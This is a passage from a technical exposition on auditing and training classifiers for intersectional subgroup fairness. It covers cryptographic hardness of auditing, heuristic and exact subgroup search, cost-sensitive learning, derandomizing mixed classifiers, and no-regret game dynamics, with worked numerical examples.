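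In LWE, each sample consists of a random list of numbers x and a number y. Either y is unrelated to x, or it is computed by multiplying x by a secret list s, adding a little noise and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number. The task is to tell which is the case. Without the noise, ordinary algebra would reveal s from enough samples. The sub-exponential LWE assumption holds that, for any α below 1, no algorithm running in time 2^(d^α) can do noticeably better than guessing, where d is the length of x.

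The proof converts LWE samples into a classifier's decisions. It uses a continuous version of LWE, in which the attributes x are Gaussian and y is s·x plus noise, modulo a small number T. The classifier accepts a person if y is in the lower half of its range and rejects them otherwise. If y is purely random, the decisions are unrelated to the attributes, so every halfspace has zero violation. If y is computed from the secret s, the decisions form thin parallel bands that alternate between acceptance and rejection as s·x increases.

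In the second case, the halfspaces "s·x is above T/6" and "s·x is below T/3" together cover everyone and overlap only in the strip where s·x is between T/6 and T/3. This strip lies inside an accepting band, so the classifier accepts almost everyone in it, compared with half of the population overall. Adding the excess acceptance in the two halfspaces counts the strip twice, so the sum equals the excess in the whole population, which is zero, plus the excess in the strip, which is about half the strip's share of the population. At least one halfspace must therefore have a violation of about a quarter of the strip's share or more. An auditor that could reliably detect this violation could also tell LWE samples from random ones.

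Hsu and colleagues derive three consequences for general halfspaces under Gaussian data. No polynomial-time auditor can guarantee finding a subgroup whose violation is even a 1/poly(d) fraction of the worst one, where d is now the number of protected attributes and poly(d) is any fixed power of d. Nor can it guarantee finding one whose violation is within an additive error of the worst, if that error must shrink slightly faster than 1/√(log d). Both limits hold even if the auditor only has to decide whether an unfair subgroup exists.

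The same paper also gives an algorithm for halfspaces through the origin, where the cutoff is zero and every subgroup contains exactly half of a Gaussian population. For any fixed ε, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a subgroup whose violation is within ε of the largest. Hsu and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for a nontrivial combinatorial family of subgroups. The algorithm is far from practical, since the number of samples grows as d raised to a power that grows with 1/ε. If that power were only 1/ε, 18 attributes and an error of 0.02 would require 18^50 samples, roughly 10^63. The family also cannot single out a minority, because every subgroup in it is half the population.

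*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the negative results to this restricted family. The earlier proof needed two parallel halfspaces, at least one with a boundary that misses the origin. The new proof uses only the halfspace "s·x is above zero". Within it, the bands alternate between accepting and rejecting as s·x increases, starting with an accepting band. Since the bell curve falls away from its centre, each accepting band contains slightly more people than the rejecting band after it. These differences add up to an excess proportional to the width of the bands, and Huang and Juba use Fourier analysis to bound that excess.

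Under the sub-exponential LWE assumption, therefore, no polynomial-time auditor for halfspaces through the origin can guarantee an additive error of 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) for any c > 0, or guarantee finding a subgroup with at least a 1/poly(d) fraction of the worst violation. This is compatible with the positive result, which keeps ε fixed as the number of attributes d grows, because the hardness result concerns an error tolerance that shrinks with d. The violations in the hard cases also shrink as d grows.

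All the Gaussian results assume that LWE is hard. They are also asymptotic, so they give no running time for an audit with, say, 18 attributes. If the assumption holds, they rule out a general proof that auditing halfspaces to high precision is easy because the data are well behaved.

### Found subgroups and failed searches

Any subgroup the auditor finds is easy to check. Anyone with the data can count its members, compute its acceptance rate, and multiply its share of the data by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. If the product exceeds γ, the classifier violates the standard on that data set, even if the auditor found the subgroup by a heuristic or a guess. A doubtful reader can repeat the calculation on a fresh sample.

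A failed search can't be checked this way. Unless the auditor can show that its method would have found a violation if there were one, there could be any amount of unfairness in the subgroups it missed. In the game, an auditor that misses subgroups also weakens the guarantee from an approximate equilibrium.

Kearns and colleagues use linear regression as their heuristic in the experiments. For a general cost-sensitive problem, they fit one regression to predict the cost of each label, then give each person the label with the lower predicted cost. In the auditor's problem, leaving someone out always has zero cost, so the subgroup consists of everyone whose predicted cost of inclusion is negative, which is a linear threshold rule on the protected attributes. Least-squares regression is fast even on large data sets, and they note that other standard learning methods, such as boosting, logistic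 regression or neural networks, could replace it.

Regression minimizes squared prediction error, which is a different aim from finding the subgroup with the lowest total cost. The toy population shows how far apart the two can be. Let the classifier accept all black men and white women and nobody else, and run the search for over-acceptance. The costs of inclusion, multiplied by n, are:

| | Men | Women | Average |
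|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| White | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average cost is zero for men, women, black people and white people, so a regression on race and sex gives both attributes a weight of zero and predicts a cost of zero for everyone, and the heuristic finds no violation. Yet a linear threshold rule can define the subgroup "black and male", which has a violation of 0.125. The regression would detect the pattern if the auditor added a column for the product of race and sex, but 20 attributes have 190 pairwise products and about a million products of all orders.

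Real data are rarely this symmetrical, and a regression may do well on them. But as Hsu and colleagues observe, the heuristic has no theoretical guarantee, so when it finds no violation, we don't know how strong the evidence is that none exists.

### Brute force and trees

Brute force has no such gap where it is feasible. With two protected attributes, the auditor can find every way a line divides the data by trying the lines through pairs of data points. The data set of Kearns and colleagues has 1,994 communities, which gives about two million lines, few enough that brute force can check a heuristic on two of the attributes. With all 18 attributes, the auditor would need to try the hyperplanes through every set of 18 communities, and there are more than 10^43 of those sets.

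Conjunctions are easier to list. For each attribute, a conjunction either names one value or leaves the attribute out, so the number of conjunctions is the product of (number of values + 1) over the attributes, minus one for the conjunction that names nothing. This number grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

Tree-based methods avoid checking every subgroup by splitting the data one attribute at a time. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a technique from psychometrics for checking whether a test question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. FairTree looks for groups in which a model's predictions are worse, so it tests the model's loss, not the parity of acceptance rates. It handles continuous attributes such as age directly, whereas older tools such as SliceFinder and SliceLine need the user to divide them into categories first, and poorly placed boundaries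 can hide a group.

One version of FairTree sorts people by an attribute and adds up their residuals (prediction minus outcome, after subtracting the average residual) in that order. If the running total strays too far from zero, the method splits the data at the point where it strays furthest. Apart from a scaling factor, the running total is the familiar share times gap:

test statistic = (√n / σ) × share(g) × |average residual in g − overall average residual|

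where g is everyone below the cutoff and σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. At the 5% significance level the largest value must exceed 1.358. With 1,000 people and σ = 0.5, a share times gap of about 0.021 is enough. A second test on the squared residuals looks for groups in which the model is erratic without being wrong in a consistent direction. The other version of FairTree shuffles group membership, 5,000 times by default, to see how large a difference chance alone produces. In Debelak's simulations both versions had satisfactory rates of false alarms, and the running-total version detected more of the real differences.

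The significance tests make a positive finding more trustworthy, but the search can still miss badly treated subgroups. In the toy population with coin-flip labels, the average residual is +0.5 for black men and white women and −0.5 for black women and white men, but it is zero for men, women, black people and white people overall. A tree that tests one attribute at a time therefore has no basis for a first split and never reaches the intersections.

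### Exact search by mixed-integer optimization

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, published in January 2026, applies mixed-integer optimization to the auditor's search. This method handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver keeps the best solution found so far and a bound on how good any solution could be. When that solution's value equals the bound, the solver has proved that the solution is optimal.

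For conjunctions, the formulation has one yes/no variable for each attribute value, which records whether the conjunction requires it. Linear constraints put each person in the subgroup if they have every required value and keep them out if they lack one. The objective is the subgroup violation, which is linear in membership. For linear threshold rules, the solver needs a yes/no variable for every person, which makes the problem much harder.

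The paper also connects the search to Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, a measure from 2025 for comparing two populations. It is the largest difference, over all conjunctions, between the fraction of one population and the fraction of the other that belong to the subgroup. If the two populations are the people a classifier accepts and the people it rejects, then for every subgroup

discrepancy(g) = violation(g) / [rate(D) × (1 − rate(D))]

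In the toy case, black men are half of those accepted and none of those rejected, so the discrepancy is 0.5, which equals 0.125 / 0.25. The denominator is the same for every subgroup, so the same subgroup is worst under both measures, but their values can differ greatly. For a classifier that accepts 10% of people, a violation of 0.02 corresponds to a discrepancy of about 0.22, so an auditor should not use the same tolerance for both.

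The experiments use five data sets from the 2018 US census survey of California.

| Data set | People | Protected attributes | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 |
| Travel time | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 |
| Mobility | 80,329 | 11 | 11,567,699 |
| Employment | 378,817 | 11 | 18,381,599 |
| Public coverage | 138,554 | 12 | 56,008,799 |

An auditor who lists every conjunction and checks people against it one at a time needs about 240 million membership checks for the income data and nearly 8 trillion for public coverage. The researchers instead gave a commercial solver, Gurobi, samples of 50,000 people and a limit of 10,000 seconds. They audited the true labels as if a perfect classifier had produced them, so the violations measure disparities in the data themselves.

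For conjunctions, the solver proved that it had found the worst subgroup on all five data sets. A ten-minute limit gave the same results, but five minutes was sometimes too short. Conjunctions are also easy to read. On the travel time data, the one with the largest discrepancy was "female and white", whereas the linear rule was a sum of 18 weighted terms.

For linear threshold rules, the solver did not reach a proven optimum in the time allowed, but it found subgroups with notably larger violations than GerryFair, the published software of Kearns and colleagues, which searches by regression. It usually did so on the full data sets too, with a limit of 24 hours. The typical run came within 2% of its final value after a few minutes, although on the employment data the solver needed about 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair. These results show that the regression heuristic missed worse subgroups,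 but the solver may not have found the worst ones either.

A second experiment tested classifiers trained to meet a false positive tolerance, 0.01 on four of the data sets and 0.005 on mobility. On the public coverage data, the solver found a conjunction for which GerryFair's classifier exceeded the tolerance on its own training data. GerryFair's subgroups include every conjunction, because having all k required values is the same as having at least k of them. Its auditor may have overlooked the subgroup, or the training may have stopped before the game settled.

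Even a solver's report that no violation exists is weaker than a mathematical proof. Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers get part of their speed from rounding and from complicated shortcuts for discarding possibilities, either of which can make a solver wrongly report that no solution exists. Building solvers that also output a checkable proof is still a research problem. For data that are close to Gaussian, Hsu and colleagues point to recent methods that test whether a data set has the properties a learning algorithm's guarantee requires. If the data pass and the algorithm finds no significant violation, the auditor can certify the classifier as fair, up to the algorithm's error and for the subgroups it covers.

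## The learner's move: classification with adjusted costs

The auditor searches G for the subgroup that the learner's mixture of classifiers treats worst. Given the penalty weights, the learner searches H for the classifier with the lowest error plus penalties. Kearns and colleagues show that the learner's search, like the auditor's, is a cost-sensitive classification problem, so the learner can solve it by ordinary training with different costs.

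### A cost for each decision

Take false positive fairness, where every rate is a false positive rate and share(g) is the fraction of the whole population who belong to g and have a negative label. Let w(g) be the net price on g, meaning the multiplier on over-acceptance minus the multiplier on under-acceptance. Apart from a constant that is the same for every classifier, the learner's loss from a classifier h is

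err(h) + Σ over g of w(g) × share(g) × [rate(h, g) − rate(h)]

Suppose that h accepts person i, who has a negative label, in a data set of n people. This adds 1/n to the error. It also adds w(g)/n for each subgroup g that contains i, because it raises the false positive rate in g. Finally, it raises the overall rate, which narrows the excess of every over-accepted subgroup, including those that i does not belong to. Therefore

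cost of accepting i = (1/n) × [1 + Σ over g containing i of w(g) − Σ over all g of w(g) × f(g)]

where f(g) is the fraction of all people with negative labels who are in g. Rejecting i costs nothing. People with positive labels don't enter the false positive rate, so they keep their usual costs, 1/n for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance.

Suppose a subgroup contains 20% of the people with negative labels, and the auditor puts a weight of 5 on over-accepting it. In units of 1/n, wrongly accepting a member costs 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, and wrongly accepting anyone else costs 1 − 1 = 0. The learner has a strong reason to stop wrongly accepting members, but no reason to avoid wrongly accepting other people, since that also narrows the gap. If the weight is on under-acceptance instead, wrongly accepting a member costs 1 − 5 + 1 = −3, so the learner gains by making the mistake. The learner can therefore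 equalize error rates by making more errors on one group as well as by making fewer on another.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how to feed these costs to a standard training program. Each person's new label is the decision with the lower cost, and their weight is the difference between the two costs. In the example, a member with a negative label is relabeled "reject" with weight 5, or "accept" with weight 3 if the price is on under-acceptance. One training run is enough, however many subgroups have a price, because the total cost is a sum over people and the prices are fixed before the run starts. The program doesn't need the fairness definition or the protected attributes as input. The developer needs those attributes to compute the costs, but the finished classifier doesn't have to use them.

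Agarwal and colleagues constrain raw gaps, without multiplying them by the group's share of the population. Their cost formula therefore divides each group's Lagrange multiplier by that share, so a multiplier of 1 on a group with 1% of the population adds 100 to the cost of accepting each member. In the formula of Kearns and colleagues, it adds about 1, whatever the group's size. The training weights thus reflect the weaker protection that Kearns and colleagues give small groups.

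### The costs in the four-cell example

Under statistical parity the penalty applies to people with either label. Kearns and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to both of a person's costs never changes which classifier is best, so we can set the cost of every rejection to zero. The cost of accepting person i is then

(1/n) × [e + Σ over g containing i of w(g) − Σ over all g of w(g) × share(g)]

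where e is 1 if i has a negative label and −1 if i has a positive label, since accepting that person avoids an error.

In the four-cell game, black men and white women have positive labels, and the equilibrium multipliers sum to 4. The auditor can put all of this on over-acceptance of black men. It can also put 1 on each intersection, penalizing over-acceptance of black men and white women and under-acceptance of black women and white men. The costs of acceptance, in units of 1/n, are:

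| Group | Price of 4 on black men | Price of 1 on each intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | −1 + 4 − 1 = 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| White women | −1 + 0 − 1 = −2 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Black women | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| White men | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

With a weight of 4 on black men, these costs add up to zero for each of the three classifiers in H, so each still has a loss of 0.4.

If H is enlarged to all 16 ways of labelling the four groups, the learner can accept only white women, which lowers its loss by 2/4, from 0.4 to −0.1. This classifier rejects every black man, and the auditor's single penalty does not discourage that. If the auditor puts its whole budget of 10 on the same constraint, the learner does even better by accepting everyone except black men.

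With a penalty weight of 1 on each intersection, accepting and rejecting give the same loss for every person. All 16 labellings therefore have a loss of 0.4, and enlarging H doesn't help the learner. If the auditor penalizes only one subgroup's unfairness in one direction, the learner can mistreat that subgroup in the opposite direction or move the unfairness elsewhere, so the auditor must also spread its weight. With a cap of 10, it plays each of the four penalties with probability 0.1 and no penalty with probability 0.6.

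### Why the reply is one classifier and the solution is a mixture

When the auditor's penalties are fixed, the learner never needs to mix classifiers. A mixture's loss is the average of its members' losses, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best member.

The solution of the game must do well against every set of penalties the auditor could choose, not only the current one. Even with all 16 labellings available, only the two constant ones meet the tolerance, because the other 14 have violations of at least 0.125. Enlarging H therefore doesn't produce a single classifier that can replace the mixture. At the equilibrium penalties all 16 labellings tie, so a training run could return any of them, including the gerrymandered one. The procedures for solving the game find the mixture's proportions by averaging the learner's replies over many rounds.

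### Deploying a mixture

Because the bank draws a new classifier for each application, two applicants with identical files can get different answers, and so can one applicant who applies twice. In the four-cell solution, a black woman has a 40% chance of acceptance on each application, and if she can apply three times, her chance of at least one acceptance is 78%.

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) lists the practical objections to randomized classifiers. They are hard to test and debug, they complicate production systems, and some practitioners object to them on ethical grounds. They also fail against people who can retry. If a randomized spam filter stops each copy of a message 99% of the time, a spammer who sends 300 copies has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov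 and Roth, 2026) adds that randomness at prediction time makes decisions harder to audit and reproduce.

There are also arguments for randomness. Cotter and colleagues note that people often accept a lottery as fair if they trust the mechanism, whatever their own result. Some scarce goods, such as places at an oversubscribed school, are already allocated by lottery. But a lottery usually gives equally qualified people the same chance, whereas the four-cell mixture gives people who deserve rejection a 40% chance of acceptance and people who deserve acceptance only a 60% chance.

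The developer must also store and maintain every classifier in the mixture. The mixtures in three of the experiments by Cotter and colleagues had only four or five classifiers, but a procedure that adds one per round can produce hundreds unless the developer prunes the result.

### Replacing the mixture with one rule

The simplest remedy is to train the learner once more at the final Lagrange multipliers and keep that classifier. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses this method, accepting a possible loss of accuracy or fairness. Agarwal and colleagues also try a grid of multipliers and keep the classifier with the best trade-off. Their grid search closely matched the mixtures on test data, but it is practical only with few groups. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for statistical parity and six for a standard that also compares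 error rates, and Agarwal and colleagues judged both too large to search.

Another approach turns the mixture's acceptance probabilities into fixed decisions, usually by accepting everyone whose probability is above one half. In the four-cell solution, black men and white women have a probability of 60% and the others 40%, so this rule accepts all black men and white women and nobody else. Thresholding therefore turns a fair mixture back into the gerrymandered classifier.

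Hashing avoids this. A hash function turns an applicant's file into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same file. The bank accepts the applicant if the number is below their probability, so about 60% of black men get in. In the 2019 experiments on law school data, thresholding at one half changed the measured fairness gap on test data by 0.11, while hashing changed it by 0.03. On recidivism data, thresholding did slightly better than hashing, so the choice matters most when many probabilities are far from 0 and 1.

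Hashing works only if files differ. Cotter and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can closely match a randomized one that often accepts and often rejects the same common input. If the bank's files contain only race and sex, every black man has the same file, so a deterministic rule accepts all of them or none, and their acceptance rate differs from 60% by at least 40 percentage points.

If files are all different, the errors from fixing the random choices average out. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) bounds the extra error by a multiple of √(p × ln(1/δ)), where p is the probability of the most common input and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Because δ enters only through a logarithm, the same reasoning can cover many subgroups at once. For example, with 100,000 equally common files and an independent draw for each, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums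 of independent draws, shows that the violations of a million subgroups all stay within 0.01 of the mixture's with probability 99%.

Hashing does not make decisions consistent for applicants who are similar but not identical. Two black men whose files differ by one dollar of income get unrelated numbers, and in the four-cell solution they get different answers 48% of the time. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) measure this with metric fairness, which allows the difference in treatment between two people to grow only in proportion to the distance between them. They prove that hashing can be almost as bad on this measure as deciding every case by a separate coin flip.

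Wu and colleagues also show that drawing one random threshold for everybody preserves metric fairness perfectly, but the group rates can then be far from the mixture's. In the four-cell solution, a threshold below 0.4 accepts everyone, one above 0.6 rejects everyone, and one in between accepts exactly the black men and white women. The bank is in effect drawing one classifier from the mixture and applying it to the whole population, with a 20% chance of drawing the gerrymandered one. As a compromise, they propose a locality-sensitive hash, which tends to give similar people the same number. It keeps the overall rates close to the mixture's with a modest loss of metric fairness, provided that the developer can say which applicants count as similar.

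### When derandomizing is hard

Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, study a related problem, in which one classifier must have low error on each of k data distributions, such as the patients of k hospitals. Efficient algorithms for this problem output mixtures. Larsen and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always output a single efficient classifier that does nearly as well as the best one in H, under the standard assumption that efficient randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in NP. The result holds even if ordinary training is easy and the algorithm knows the distributions exactly.

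The proof uses the problem of assigning yes or no to each person so that each of many overlapping groups gets as many yeses as noes. It is NP-hard to distinguish cases where this is possible from cases where every assignment leaves some group well out of balance. For each group, the proof creates two distributions over the same members, one in which everyone's correct label is yes and one in which it is no. A fixed classifier has an error of one half on both only if it splits the group evenly, so finding a fixed classifier that does this for every group would solve the problem. Flipping a coin for each person gives an expected error of one half on every distribution without any search.

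The difficulty arises when distributions give the same person different chances of a positive label. Larsen and colleagues show that it disappears if the distributions are label-consistent, meaning that a given input has the same chance of a positive label in all of them. Their algorithm first draws samples to find inputs with a clear majority label and fixes that label, which is right for every distribution. It then draws a classifier from the mixture separately for each remaining input. The number of possible inputs must be finite. A hash function can replace the long list of random draws. The result is deterministic but no smaller, because the developer still stores the whole mixture. Evaluating an input means running every member.

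If the aim is low error in each subgroup of one population, the subgroups are label-consistent. A parity constraint, which keeps a subgroup's acceptance rate from being too high or too low, is instead like limiting error on two copies of the subgroup, one labelled "reject" throughout and the other "accept". The hard cases arise from conflicting labels like these. The hardness theorem doesn't directly cover the fairness game, where a constant classifier always satisfies parity, but the method for label-consistent data doesn't solve that game either.

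Progress in 2026 came mainly on goals that involve predicting outcomes. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a deterministic predictor with low error on every group, using the same order of data as the randomized version and no extra training runs. Noarov and Roth do the same for multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to be accurate in every subgroup. To reach a calibration error of ε, their method needs data growing roughly as 1/ε³, which is the best possible, while earlier deterministic methods needed roughly 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, their method needs about a thousand times less data, ignoring constants and logarithms.

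Their method leaves little randomness to remove on common inputs. It measures the average outcome for each input that recurs in the data and allows only predictions near that average, within a margin that shrinks as the input becomes more frequent. Rare inputs keep a wide margin, but fixing their random choices has little effect on the totals. This works because a prediction can be any number between 0 and 1, so a common type of applicant can receive a score of 0.6 every time. With yes/no decisions, a bank that knows only its applicants' race and sex can accept 60% of black men only by a random draw.

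## Repeated play until neither side can gain much

The learner and the auditor can each find a best response, but if each keeps replying to the other's latest move, their play never settles. In the four-cell example, these replies cycle forever, though their average can still approach an equilibrium. How fast it does so depends on a quantity called regret.

### Regret

After T rounds, a player can ask how it would have done with one fixed move against everything the opponent played. Regret is the shortfall:

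learner's regret = its total loss − the total loss of the best single classifier against the same penalties

auditor's regret = the total payoff of the best single penalty against the same classifiers − its own total payoff

Suppose that over four rounds the learner alternates between copying and a constant classifier, starting with copying, and that the auditor penalizes over-acceptance of black men exactly when the learner copies. The learner loses 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, a total of 3. Against the same penalties, always using a constant classifier would have lost 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.5, and always copying would have lost 2. The learner's regret is therefore 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, or 0.375 per round.

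The auditor's best fixed move was to penalize in every round, which would have earned 1 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.5. It earned 3, so its regret is −0.5, or −0.125 per round. A player who sees the opponent's current move and plays a best response never has positive regret, because no fixed move does better in any round.

### Why average play is nearly an equilibrium

Let D̄ be the mixed classifier that draws one of the learner's T moves at random, let λ̄ be the average of the auditor's T moves, and let V be the average payoff per round. The argument goes back to Freund and Schapire and has three steps.

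1. The payoff is linear in the auditor's move, so any classifier's average loss over the T rounds equals its loss against λ̄. By the definition of regret, V is the lowest loss that any classifier achieves against λ̄, plus the learner's average regret.
2. The payoff is also linear in the learner's move, so V is the highest payoff that any penalty achieves against D̄, minus the auditor's average regret.
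3. Setting the two expressions for V equal gives

   highest payoff against D̄ − lowest loss against λ̄ = sum of the two average regrets

The payoff of the pair (D̄, λ̄) lies between the two numbers on the left, so neither player can gain more than the difference between those numbers, called the duality gap, by changing only its own strategy. The average pair is therefore an approximate equilibrium, with ν at most the sum of the average regrets.

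In the four-round example, D̄ copies half the time and λ̄ penalizes half the time. The auditor could raise the payoff to 0.625 by always penalizing, and the learner could lower it to 0.375 with a constant classifier. The gap between these two payoffs is 0.25, which equals 0.375 − 0.125.

Any method that drives average regret to zero thus solves the game. Freund and Schapire's method gives each row of the payoff table a weight and plays rows in proportion to their weights. After each round, it shrinks each row's weight according to the loss that playing the row would have caused. For losses between 0 and 1 and N rows, the average regret after T rounds is at most √(2 ln N / T) + ln N / T, whatever the opponent does. In rock, paper, scissors, which has three rows, this bound is about 0.048 after 1,000 rounds. The method also gives a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem.

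The averaging argument needs only a payoff that is linear in both players' moves. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) applies it to reinforcement learning, in a game between a learner and a regulator where the learner chooses rules for acting over time instead of classifiers.

### Exponentiated gradient, for a short list of subgroups

A player who keeps a weight for every move needs a list of moves short enough to store. If G contains only a few subgroups, the auditor has such a list. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the auditor adjust its weights gradually while the learner best-responds. The weighting rule, called exponentiated gradient, is essentially Freund and Schapire's. The auditor keeps a score for each constraint, starting at zero, and every round has four steps:

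1. The auditor converts the scores into multipliers. The multiplier on constraint k is C × exp(score of k) / (1 + the sum of exp(score) over all constraints). The 1 in the denominator is the weight on taking no action.
2. The learner calls its oracle once to find the classifier with the lowest loss under these multipliers.
3. The auditor adds η times that classifier's signed violation of each constraint to the constraint's score, where η is a fixed learning rate.
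4. The program averages the moves so far and stops if neither player could gain more than ν against the averages.

The learner replies to the current multipliers, so its regret is at most zero and only the auditor's counts. Agarwal and colleagues bound the auditor's average regret after t rounds by

C × ln(K + 1) / (η × t) + η × ρ² × C

where K is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest absolute value of a signed violation for any classifier in H. A small η makes the auditor slow to react, which increases the first term. A large η makes it overreact, which increases the second. With η = ν / (2ρ²C), the procedure reaches an approximate equilibrium within 4ρ²C² ln(K + 1) / ν² rounds.

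The four-cell game has eight constraints and a cap of 10. Its ρ is 0.15 because the copying classifier is 0.15 below the limit on under-acceptance of black men. For ν = 0.05, the bound is about 7,900 rounds. All eight multipliers start at 10/9, so the penalties for over- and under-acceptance of each group cancel, and the learner copies. Each round of copying raises the multipliers on the four broken constraints and lowers the other four. After 35 rounds, the sum of the multipliers on the broken constraints is more than 4 higher than the sum of the other four, and the learner switches to a constant classifier.

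The bound on the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of subgroups. With two constraints for each of the roughly 4 × 10^45 possible subgroups in the communities data, the bound is only about 50 times larger than with eight constraints, if ρ and C stay the same. But the auditor would have to update about 10^46 scores in every round, so the procedure is practical only when the auditor can list the subgroups.

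### Follow the perturbed leader, for a large family

For larger families of subgroups, Kearns and colleagues swap the roles. The auditor now best-responds by using its oracle to search G, so it doesn't need a list of subgroups. The learner has to keep its regret low, even though H is also too large to list.

A classifier's loss is a sum over people, so the learner can compare all classifiers on everything the auditor has done so far by keeping just one number for each of the n people. That number is the running total of the loss added by accepting that person. The oracle can then find the classifier with the lowest total loss.

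Always choosing the classifier with the lowest total loss so far, a strategy known as follow the leader, can go badly wrong. Suppose two classifiers have losses of 0.5 and 0 in the first round, 0 and 1 in the second, 1 and 0 in the third, and continue to alternate. The classifier with the lower total after each round loses 1 in the next, so the learner loses 1 in every round after the first. Either classifier alone loses about half as much in total.

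Follow the perturbed leader, a method by Kalai and Vempala, prevents this by adding a fresh random number to each person's total before calling the oracle. The learner's choice is then a random draw from a distribution that changes only slightly from one round to the next, so an opponent can't reliably catch it on the wrong classifier. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner draws m sets of random numbers and calls its oracle once for each. The resulting m classifiers approximate its current mixture.
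2. The auditor searches G for the worst subgroup under that mixture and plays its best response.
3. The learner adds the resulting costs to the running totals.

After T rounds, the program trains m more classifiers to form the final mixture. For each one, it picks a round at random and repeats that round's training with new random numbers.

Kearns and colleagues bound the learner's average regret by 2 × n^(1/4) × (1 + C) / √T. The auditor's regret would be at most zero if it saw the learner's exact mixture, but it sees only m draws, which adds a sampling error. A larger cap leaves less room for unfairness in the final mixture, so they set C = 1/ν. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure finds an approximate equilibrium after

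T = 4√n × ln(2/δ) / ν⁴

rounds. Neither H nor G appears in this formula.

For the 1,994 communities with ν = δ = 0.05, √n is 44.7, ln(2/δ) is 3.69 and ν⁴ is 0.00000625, so T is about 105 million. With C = 20, the learner's average regret is at most 0.027, which leaves about 0.01 each for the sampling errors in the auditor's replies and in the final mixture. Keeping those errors that small takes more than half a billion classifiers per round, multiplied by a constant that the paper does not specify. At a millisecond per training run, 105 million rounds would take 29 hours with one run per round and more than a million years with half a billion.

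The T rounds given by the formula are always enough, though a particular data set may need far fewer. Greater precision takes many more rounds, since halving ν multiplies T by 16. If the oracles are exact, a polynomial number of steps is enough. In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues instead used a simpler procedure that makes far fewer oracle calls per round and involves no random draws.

### Fictitious play

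In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player treats the opponent's past moves as a mixed strategy and best-responds to it. Applied to the fairness game, each round has two steps:

1. The learner averages the auditor's past multipliers and calls its oracle for the classifier with the lowest loss against that average.
2. The auditor takes the mixture that draws one of the learner's past classifiers at random, and searches G for its worst subgroup.

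Both players then add their new moves to the record, and the final mixture is the learner's whole record.

| Procedure | Learner | Auditor | Learner's training runs per round | Rounds that are always enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | Best response to the current multipliers | Adjusts every multiplier a little | 1, plus 1 for the stopping test | 4ρ²C² ln(K + 1) / ν² |
| Follow the perturbed leader | Best response to past penalties plus noise | Best response to the current mixture | m | 4√n ln(2/δ) / ν⁴ |
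| Fictitious play | Best response to the average past penalty | Best response to the average past classifier | 1 | No polynomial bound |

The learner in fictitious play follows the leader without noise, so it has no guarantee of low regret against an arbitrary opponent. But the auditor follows the same rule, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both players do so, their average strategies converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game.

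The four-cell game is small enough to work through by hand. The learner starts with the copying classifier and the auditor starts with no action. Each player then responds to the other's average play so far. The auditor penalizes over-acceptance of black men if the learner has copied more than 20% of the time, and the learner copies if the auditor has penalized less than 40% of the time. A player who is exactly indifferent switches.

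The learner copies again on its second move, since it has not yet seen a penalty. It then plays constant classifiers, so after t moves the weight on copying is 2/t. At t = 10 the weight is 0.2, the equilibrium value. But the auditor has penalized in nine of its ten moves, far more than the equilibrium frequency of 0.4, so the learner keeps avoiding the copying classifier. It returns to copying only after 23 moves, when the weight has fallen to 0.087. By t = 30, when the penalty frequency is back up to 0.4, the weight has climbed to 0.3.

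| Moves so far | Weight on copying | Frequency of penalty | Highest payoff the auditor could reach | Lowest loss the learner could reach | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| 23 | 0.087 | 0.391 | 0.457 | 0.391 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.075 |
| 68 | 0.132 | 0.397 | 0.434 | 0.397 | 0.037 |
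| 79 | 0.253 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.399 | 0.041 |
| 133 | 0.150 | 0.398 | 0.425 | 0.398 | 0.026 |

The average weight on copying swings around 0.2 by smaller and smaller amounts. The learner keeps alternating between long runs of copying and long runs of constant classifiers, so only the average converges and the developer can't simply keep the latest classifier.

### How fast fictitious play converges

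From the tenth move on, the gap in every row of the table lies between 0.30/√t and 0.41/√t. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many rounds. The gap may not shrink this fast in larger games.

Robinson's proof implies only a weak general bound, which Harold Shapiro worked out in 1958. For a table with a rows and b columns, the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(a + b − 2)), up to a constant. The exponent is −1/2 for the two-by-two game above. For the full table, with three classifiers and nine auditor moves, it is −1/10, so halving the gap could take about 1,000 times as many rounds. With 10^45 subgroups, the bound is too weak to be useful.

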